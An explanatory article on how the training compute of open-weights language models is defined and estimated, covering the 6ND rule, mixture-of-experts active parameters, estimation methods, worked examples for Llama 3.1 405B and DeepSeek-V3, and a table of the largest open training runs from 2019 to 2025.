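# Training compute of open-weights language models

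## What training compute measures and which models count as open-weights

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is the usual measure of the size of a training effort for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An open-weights model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Meta's Llama models and most models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are open-weights. OpenAI's GPT-5 is closed, so outsiders can use it only through a service.

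Most public figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database covers more than 3,500 models. Researchers treat compute as a rough proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on tests. Regulators have begun to use it to decide which models face extra duties, as in the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* examines how quickly the abilities of the best closed systems become available to everyone through open models.

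### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Nearly all the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and people often call the whole list "weights". Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens.

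Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and the training software compares the predictions with the actual text. The backward pass then calculates in which direction a small change to each parameter would have improved the result, and the software adjusts the parameters accordingly. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database's methods, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition), and a backward pass takes about twice as many. Multiplying the total of six operations by the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) gives the 6ND rule for estimating the compute of a whole run.

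Each such multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. "Floating-point" refers to the format in which computers store numbers with fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers advertise a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Some writers use "FLOPS" for both the total and the speed.

The units vary too. Some papers use the petaflop-day, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes as the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. The charts in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) use petaFLOP, a unit of 10¹⁵ operations. Some authors also count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, where Epoch AI counts two, so their totals are half as large. Epoch AI doesn't adjust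 for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips generally do 16-bit operations faster.

The scale of 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to grasp in terms of a single chip. Meta trained Llama 2 on Nvidia's A100, which Epoch AI lists with a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. Training runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the peak, a share called utilization, and Epoch AI assumes 40% for Llama 2. At that rate, one A100 would need about 250 years for 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2,500 years for 10²⁵. Ten thousand A100s would finish the larger job in roughly three months. Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million chip-hours, or 196 years on one chip, which at 40% utilization is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

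The first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP was GPT-4, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 such models and estimated that training one costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Why total size misleads

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is dense, so each token requires computation with all 405 billion parameters. Most large open models released since then are mixtures of experts (MoE). In an MoE model, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts require no computation for that token.

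Such a model therefore has both a total parameter count, which determines how much memory it fills, and an active parameter count, the number used for each token, which determines the compute. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3, and 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active for its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

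Headlines rank models by total parameters. When V4-Pro came out in April 2026, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* described it as the largest open-weights model available. That was right for total parameters, and V4-Pro has about four times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. But Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took only about a quarter as much training compute, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the Llama model.

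Active parameters are a better guide to training compute than total parameters, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, while Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and only 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. Since the active sizes are equal, the difference has to come mainly from the amount of training text. This makes compute hard to estimate from outside, because anyone can count a downloaded model's parameters, but the number of training tokens is known only if the developer discloses it.

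### Which operations count

Developers train modern language models in phases. The first, pre-training, usually takes most of the compute. In it, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. Continued pre-training applies the same method to a model that has already been pre-trained, often with newer or more specialised data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate text as well as to learn from it.

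According to the DeepSeek-V4 model card, DeepSeek pre-trained the models on more than 32 trillion tokens. It then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce specialist models for different domains, and merged them into a single model by distillation, which trains one model to imitate others.

Training compute in the full sense covers all of these phases. Epoch AI's documentation is not quite consistent about fine-tuning. Its field guide defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while its estimation guide puts fine-tuning in a separate column, which is filled in for only 7% of models. For a long time this hardly mattered. Epoch AI lists 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3 in January 2025, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, a difference of 6%. The gaps are wider in later families, where a figure for the first model can be badly out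 of date for the last. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) has 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) has 4.2 × 10²⁴, and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) has 5.8 × 10²⁴.

A model's training compute excludes the work that comes before the final run. Developers train many smaller models to choose their data and settings, and some large runs fail and have to be restarted. This work uses chips and money, but it isn't part of the arithmetic that produced the released weights, and developers rarely publish it. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of what a developer spent on research or what a newcomer would need to achieve the same result.

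### Open weights and open source

Epoch AI sorts models by what the public can do with them. Its three open categories differ only in their licence.

| Epoch AI's category | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Download the weights and use them freely | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Open weights (restricted use) | Download them, with conditions on use | Llama 3.1 405B |
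| Open weights (non-commercial) | Download them, but not for business use | Mistral Large 2 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software to the developer's or a partner's servers | GPT-5 |
| Hosted access (no API) | Use the model only through a hosted product such as a chat site | Inflection-1 |
| Unreleased | Nothing | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician |

The conditions vary in strictness. Moonshot added one to a standard permissive licence for Kimi K2, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence for Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is much stricter and forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models (The Decoder, *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*). These distinctions don't affect a count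 of training compute, and all three categories are open-weights.

"Open source" is a stricter term, though companies use it loosely. The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for software, published a definition for AI in late 2024. Meta calls Llama open source, but TIME noted that it fails this definition, which requires the training data and code as well as the model. Mozilla describes the data requirement more narrowly, as a "data recipe". Even on that reading, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases qualified. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium's release as an example of a complete one, with weights, data and training code published together.

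### Awkward cases

Some developers run a model as a service for days, or even a year, before publishing its weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17 and promised the weights for July 27. Moonshot met that date. xAI launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and released the weights in August 2025. A model is closed until its weights are out, so it makes sense for a record of open models to use the date the weights became available, even though the training happened much earlier. Databases can be slow to record these releases. Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models still lists Grok 2 as available only through an API.

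A model does not count as open-weights if its developer has only promised to release the weights. When Grok 2's weights came out, Musk said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months, and he repeated the pledge in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). No release appears to have followed. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. If announcements counted, the open-weights model with the most training compute would be one that nobody outside xAI can download. Mozilla labels such models separately as "weights promised, not shipped". Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model that has not been trained cannot enter the database.

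DeepSeek released R1, an updated R1, V3.1 and V3.2 between V3 and V4, and all four use the V3 design. When a developer builds on a pre-trained base, Epoch AI includes the base's compute in the new model's total. This correctly measures the computation used to produce each model, but adding the totals together would overstate the developer's compute use by counting the same pre-training run several times. The rule gives odder results when the base comes from another company. Nous Research and Arcee AI made Hermes 2 Theta by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nearly all of the compute used to produce Hermes was Meta's. Epoch AI leaves the compute field for Hermes blank. A fine-tune of this kind doesn't show how large a training run its developers could afford, and it should not count as a compute record.

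### The largest run and the strongest model

There are two ways to track how much compute goes into open models. The largest-run series gives the compute used in the largest training run to date whose resulting model anyone can download, so it can only rise or stay flat. The strongest-model series gives the compute used to train the best open model at each date, and it can fall.

In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was released with a higher score than Llama 3.1 405B on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 and was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Llama scores 129 and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times as much. Epoch AI rates both compute figures "Confident", meaning accurate to within a factor of three. Even if Llama's figure were three times too high and DeepSeek-V3's three times too low, Llama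 would still have used more compute. The difference in capability is less certain because the error ranges of the two scores overlap. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had already scored higher than Llama in September, but by a negligible margin. DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, is clearly ahead of Llama, with a score of 140 and about a tenth of the compute.

The strongest-model series also depends on who ranks the models. Epoch AI takes the open model with the highest ECI on each day, but a model with too few public test results gets no score, and V4-Pro had no score in the May 2026 data. DeepSeek's model card describes V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, as the best open model. Artificial Analysis ranked it second among open reasoning models in April 2026, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has fewer total parameters. The largest-run series doesn't depend on these rankings, but it requires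 a compute estimate for every contender.

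## How to estimate the training compute of one model

Estimating an open-weights model's training compute mostly involves finding out how much text the developer used, or finding a substitute for that number. Analysts have four methods, roughly from most to least reliable: use a figure stated by the developer, apply the 6ND rule, calculate from hardware and training time, or infer compute from the run's cost or the model's test scores. Epoch AI used all four to compile a list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

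| Method | What it requires | Example from Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | A published total | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 6ND | Active parameters and training tokens | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware and time | Chips, hours, peak speed, utilization | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost | Spending and a price per chip-hour | Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Test scores | Results on several benchmarks | GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

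A developer's own figure comes first because only the developer has the training logs. It still needs checking, since it often covers only pre-training and can contain plain errors. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 popular open models, and had to discard 46 of the 338 emissions disclosures it found. For Cosmos-Reason1-7B, Nvidia disclosed 3.26 × 10²¹ FLOP and 5,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute but about ten times its estimated emissions. The model's page no longer gives the emissions figure.

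### Where the factor of six comes from

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication by weight matrices. A layer whose matrix W has n rows and m columns has nm parameters. For each token, the layer takes a list x of m numbers and outputs y = Wx, a list of n numbers. Each weight multiplies one input number, and the product is added to a running sum. The layer's forward pass therefore takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2nm FLOP per token.

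The backward pass begins with a list g of the rates at which the prediction error changes with each of the n outputs. From g, the training software computes Wᵀg, the same rates for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own backward pass. This is another multiplication by the whole matrix, so it takes 2nm FLOP. The software also computes how the error changes with each weight. For the weight in row i and column j, this rate is gᵢxⱼ, which requires one multiplication, plus one addition to combine it with the values from other tokens in the batch. Doing this for all nm weights takes another 2nm FLOP.

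The three multiplications have separate names in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024): Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad. Together they cost 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and over all the matrices and all the tokens the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Changing the weights themselves adds very little, because it happens once per batch and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

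The rule closely reproduces older published figures. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, the rule and the table both give 5.63 × 10²³. The match is so close that the published figures were probably calculated with the same rule. The constant varies somewhat with a model's design. Wang and colleagues put it between 5 and 8 for most language models and use 6 as their baseline.

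### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta describes its largest Llama 3.1 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) as a dense model with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta states 3.8 × 10²⁵. It very likely did the same multiplication, so the match confirms the inputs without testing the rule.

The hardware provides a partial test. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and reports about 400 trillion FLOP per second from each when all of them were running. It reports this as 41% utilization, which implies a peak of about 1,000 trillion. At the reported speed, the whole cluster does 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would finish the run in 67 days. Meta also reports that training was making progress for more than 90% of the elapsed time, so the run would take at most 74 days. The same document includes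 a log of interruptions over 54 days of pre-training, roughly three quarters of such a run. The figures are therefore consistent, although Meta's speed figure depends on a count of the model's FLOP.

Disclosed carbon emissions provide another way to estimate chip-hours. Wang and colleagues list disclosed emissions of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and electricity generation worldwide emits an average of about 0.445 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, the emissions correspond to 29 million chip-hours and imply a utilization of 37% over the whole run. If the 8,930 tonnes include emissions from cooling, the chip-hours were fewer and the utilization was higher.

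### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so N has to be the active count. DeepSeek gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An outsider can verify the 37 billion from the model's published dimensions. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 187 million parameters in a typical layer for attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones, and 11.3 billion in 257 experts. Each token uses nine experts, eight chosen by the router and one shared by all tokens, which together have 396 million parameters. The first three layers have ordinary networks instead of experts, but these also have 396 million parameters, so every layer uses about 0.58 billion parameters per token. The 61 layers together use 35.6 billion, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and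 back add 0.9 billion each, for a total of about 37.5 billion.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on 2,048 H800s, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the chip-seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 34% of the 16-bit peak. This is a little below Meta's figure and well within the normal range, so the reported tokens, parameters and hours are consistent with each other.

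Utilization depends on which peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. Against the 8-bit peak, the same run, with the same number of operations, had a utilization of only about 17%.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, using a general cost model for language models. DeepSeek reports 2.8 million chip-hours for all stages of training. Most of the difference in FLOP comes from the cost model's assumption of 13.4 trillion tokens.

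### When the token count is missing

If a developer has disclosed its hardware but not its data, the calculation runs in the other direction:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

If DeepSeek had published only its chip-hours, an analyst who assumed 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak would estimate 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 17% more than 6ND gives. Utilizations in the usual range of 30 to 50% would give estimates from 2.9 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Errors of this size are tolerable when the largest and smallest runs of interest differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

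Uncertainty more often comes from the training time or the number of chips. Wang and colleagues found that the type of graphics chip was disclosed for 18% of the popular open models they examined, the number of chips for 8% and the training time for 3%. When these figures are missing, analysts rely on news reports and executives' remarks about the size of a data centre. Epoch AI used this method to estimate Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while its database now lists 3.5 × 10²⁶.

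Sometimes the number of training tokens, D, can be calculated from the training settings by multiplying the batch size in tokens by the number of steps. In the main configuration for Llama 3.1 405B, 128 groups of chips each processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for a batch size of 16.8 million tokens. However, batch sizes can change during a run. Meta started with 4 million tokens per batch and doubled the size twice, so applying the final batch size to every step would overstate D.

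### What 6ND leaves out

The rule counts only operations that involve weights, so it leaves out attention's operations between tokens, whose number grows with the length of the text. To process one token, each layer compares it with the tokens before it and then combines information from them. By the formulas for Llama 3 in *LIMINAL* (2025), these two steps take 4dT FLOP per layer in the forward pass, where d is the model's width and T is the number of earlier tokens. Training triples this, as it does for the operations that involve weights. Since each token is compared only with earlier ones, T averages half the length S of the text window, and a model with L layers needs an extra 6LdS FLOP per token.

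Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With Meta's standard context window of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 1.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, about 4% of the 2.4 × 10¹² that 6N gives. With a window of 131,072 tokens, it adds 67%. For this reason, Meta left long texts until the end of pre-training, when it used about 800 billion tokens to extend the window in six steps.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that those 800 billion tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion. In that case, they add 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6ND and at most 1.3 × 10²⁴ for attention. Attention in the main stage adds another 1.6 × 10²⁴, so the total is at most 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13% above the stated figure.

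Attention accounts for a larger share of training compute in small models. For Llama 3 8B, 6ND gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10²³. Adding attention over the full window, without halving it for causal masking, brings the total to 9.1 × 10²³, so attention probably explains most of the gap.

The extra tokens from continued pre-training count toward D in the same formula, but an analyst may leave them out. DeepSeek spent 119,000 chip-hours extending V3's context window and 5,000 on post-training. If the chips ran as fast as they did in pre-training, these stages raise the total by less than 5%, to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

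Some training techniques add operations. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with an extra module that predicts tokens further ahead, which users can discard after training. Such a module uses about 1.6 billion parameters per token, 4% of V3's active count. Developers who are short of memory may discard intermediate results and repeat the forward pass to recover them. If they repeat all of it, the chips do 8 operations per parameter instead of 6. Meta avoided this for its 8,192-token stage, and DeepSeek repeated only a few steps that take little compute.

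### Do mixtures of experts need a correction?

For MoE models, Wang and colleagues replace total parameters with active ones, then multiply the resulting estimate by 1.5. This factor would raise the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Wang and colleagues support the factor with evidence about time. Experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips and back in every layer. In one system they cite, this communication takes 34% of each training step. In another comparison, A100s reached 160 trillion FLOP per second on a dense model and 115 trillion on an MoE, so the same amount of arithmetic took 1.39 times as long. They describe the factor as covering "system-level overheads beyond FLOPs", which makes sense for a study of carbon emissions, since a chip uses power even when idle.

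Including the factor in a count of FLOP would be a mistake. The only extra arithmetic in an MoE is in the router, and DeepSeek-V3's router has 1.8 million parameters per layer, less than half a percent of the 396 million in the experts that a token uses. In the hardware method, the waiting time already shows up as lower utilization.

Even as a measure of time, 1.5 won't suit every run. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as computation in V3, so it wrote a scheduling system that does both at once. It reports that nearly all the communication overlaps with computation as a result. The 34% utilization calculated above is not far below that of Meta's dense model.

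### Reinforcement learning

The 6ND formula works for fine-tuning on existing text, but reinforcement learning needs a different one because the model also uses compute to generate its attempts, called rollouts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Generating the text takes one forward pass per token, or 2N FLOP. Many developers also run each attempt through a frozen earlier copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far from it, which costs another 2N. Learning from the attempt costs the usual 6N. The total is

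C ≈ 2NT + 2NT + 6NT = 10NT

or 8NT without the frozen copy. T is the number of prompts, times the attempts per prompt, times the combined length of a prompt and a response in tokens.

In a hypothetical example, a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, makes 16 attempts at each of a million prompts, with an average length of 10,000 tokens per attempt. T is then 160 billion tokens, and the compute is 10 × (37 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) = 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. This is less than 2% of V3's pre-training compute. The developer would need 8.9 trillion tokens of rollouts, about 55 times as many, to match pre-training.

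The formula is approximate. Some developers discard attempts that teach the model little, and these use compute only for generation. Very long responses require extra compute for attention. A larger problem is that outsiders seldom know the number of prompts or attempts, so estimates for models with heavy reinforcement learning depend on guesses about T.

Chip-hours are a poor substitute for a FLOP count in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate text during training. A chip that generates text has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, and spends much of its time waiting for them. Reinforcement learning can therefore account for a large share of a project's chip-hours but a much smaller share of its FLOP. An analyst who assumes 40% utilization for those hours will greatly overestimate the FLOP.

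Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning's share of training compute will grow. Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess and looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. They warn against using these numbers to predict the split for language models, and their largest chess model had only a billion parameters. But if the share also rises for language models, a 6ND estimate of pre-training compute will miss a growing part of the total.

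### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train on text that another model has written or rephrased. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter of the model that writes it, and processing each token of source text takes about the same.

Rephrasing training data can take a lot of compute relative to training when the trained model has few active parameters. Trinity Large, an MoE model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which by 6ND took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, supplied part of that data and describes in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) how it used rephrasing among other techniques. If a dense model with 70 billion parameters had rephrased one trillion tokens of the data, reading the originals and writing the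 new versions would have taken 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth as much as the training run.

In distillation, training the teacher model can take more compute than training the student. Google distilled its Gemma 3 models from a larger model, and *Scaling with Collapse* gives three totals for the 12-billion-parameter version. The student's own training took 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the teacher's forward passes brings the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and adding the teacher's training brings it to 5.80 × 10²⁴, more than four times the figure for the student alone.

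All three totals are defensible, but they suit different purposes. The smallest is right for comparing the size of training runs, and most databases use it. The largest is closer to the compute a newcomer would need to start from nothing. One teacher is often used to train several students, so adding its full compute to each student's total would count the same run many times. The clearest approach is to give the student's own compute as the main figure and list the teacher's separately.

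### Inference from cost or test scores

If only the cost of a training run is public, you can divide it by the rental price per chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, then use the hardware method. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's compute this way, using prices from the cloud company Scaleway. The results are rough. For example, Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI estimates between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

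Estimating training compute from a reported cost requires knowing the price per chip-hour used to calculate that cost. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek reported 5.6 million dollars, which is its chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour. The general cost model in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* came within about 10% of DeepSeek's chip-hours but put the cost at only 2.9 million dollars because it assumed a lower price. Dividing one source's cost by the other's price would therefore give an estimate that is wrong by nearly a factor of two. DeepSeek's figure also excludes earlier research and experiments, which other companies may include in theirs.

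Epoch AI has used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of closed models with no technical details. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating training compute to score, using models whose compute it knew. Sigmoids are suitable because scores start near the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. For each model with unknown compute, Epoch AI found the compute that matched the model's score on each benchmark and took the median. Because newer models score higher with the same compute, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

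Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out a model with known compute, fitting the curves to the rest and comparing the estimate with the known value. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. One of the better estimates was for Llama 3.1 405B, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against an actual 3.8 × 10²⁵. The worst was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ against an actual 1.0 × 10²⁴.

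That last error should be expected for an unusually efficient model, because the method gives a higher compute estimate for a higher score. For the same reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it did apply it to. The test involved only a handful of models, so even the factor of 2.2 is uncertain.

Epoch AI excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 when it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. These models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so part of their score comes from compute used after training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scores well above DeepSeek-V3 after only slightly more training, and a curve fitted to ordinary models would greatly overestimate the difference in their training compute. Most leading open models now reason in this way, and their parameter counts are public, so an analyst will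 usually do better to guess the number of training tokens and apply 6ND.

### Common mistakes

The most common error is to use total instead of active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Chip-hours can be used to catch the error. To do that much work in 2.664 million chip-hours, each H800 would have needed to run at 6,200 trillion FLOP per second, about three times its peak even with 8-bit numbers. When chip-hours aren't available, an MoE model that seems to have used many times more compute than its developer's other models is worth checking for this error.

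Another mistake is to count a derivative as a new training run. Fine-tuned, copied and compressed versions of a model have their own pages on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, and 6ND gives the same estimate for each of them. On a chart, they appear as a row of points at the same height, often with the same parameter count. Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B only once, however many variants it has. Wang and colleagues started with 6,638 popular repositories and removed 1,411 as duplicates.

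Using the wrong peak speed usually throws the estimate off by a factor of two. Chip makers publish a different peak for each number format, and Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for matrices in which half the entries are zero, though large training runs rarely use such matrices. Wang and colleagues give 312 trillion FLOP per second as the A100's speed in a 32-bit format called TF32. That is its 16-bit peak, and the TF32 peak for ordinary matrices is half as high. For DeepSeek-V3, combining the 8-bit peak with the customary 40% utilization gives 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the 6ND result. When the number of training tokens is known, using the wrong peak gives an implied utilization far outside the usual 30 to 50%. A value near 17% or 80% is a reason to check the number format before doubting the developer's figures.

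## The largest and the strongest open-weights training runs, 2019 to 2026

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is probably still the largest open-weights training run. Estimates for later open models are all lower than its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although Kimi K3 could have passed it if Moonshot used an unusually large amount of training text. The training compute of the strongest open model fell by more than a factor of ten in late 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 replaced Llama as the strongest, and has risen since.

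Two collections supply most of the figures for recent models. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside capability scores. Tramel (2026) lists flagship open models since January 2024, with parameter and token counts from the developers' reports. Applying 6ND to Tramel's counts for Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B gives Epoch AI's figures to two significant digits, so the two collections probably share inputs and can't be used to check each other.

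Confidence in a figure is high if the developer published both the active parameters and the training tokens, medium if part of the calculation rests on an estimate, and low if the main input is a guess. Before mid-2024, the capability lead is a judgement based on test results from the time, and some models led too briefly to list.

| Model | Developer | Weights out | Active / total parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Method | Confidence | Led in |
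|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | Google | Oct 2019 | 5.5B / 11B | 1T | 3.3 × 10²² | 6ND | High | Size |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Nov 2019 | 1.5B / 1.5B | – | about 10²¹ | 6ND, tokens assumed | Low | Capability (writing text) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Feb 2022 | 20B / 20B | 472B | 5.7 × 10²² | 6ND | High | Both |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022, on request | 175B / 175B | 300B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 6ND | High | Neither |
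| BLOOM | BigScience | Jul 2022 | 176B / 176B | 366B | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6ND | High | Both |
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | Mar 2023, by a leak | 65B / 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6ND | High | Both |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | Jul 2023 | 70B / 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 6ND | High | Both |
| Falcon-180B | TII | Sep 2023 | 180B / 180B | 3.5T | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Both |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | Apr 2024 | 70B / 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Both |
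| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | Jun 2024 | 340B / 340B | 9T | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 6ND | High | Size |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 405B / 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6ND | High | Both |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | Sep 2024 | 72B / 72B | 18T | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Capability, narrowly |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 37B / 671B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Capability |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | 37B / 671B | V3's, plus post-training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6ND plus estimate | Medium | Capability |
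| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 37B / 671B | V3's, plus post-training | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 6ND plus estimate | Medium | Capability |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Jul 2025 | 32B / 1T | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Neither |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | Jul 2025 | 22B / 235B | 36T | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Capability |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 5.1B / 117B | – | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Probably hardware | Medium | Neither |
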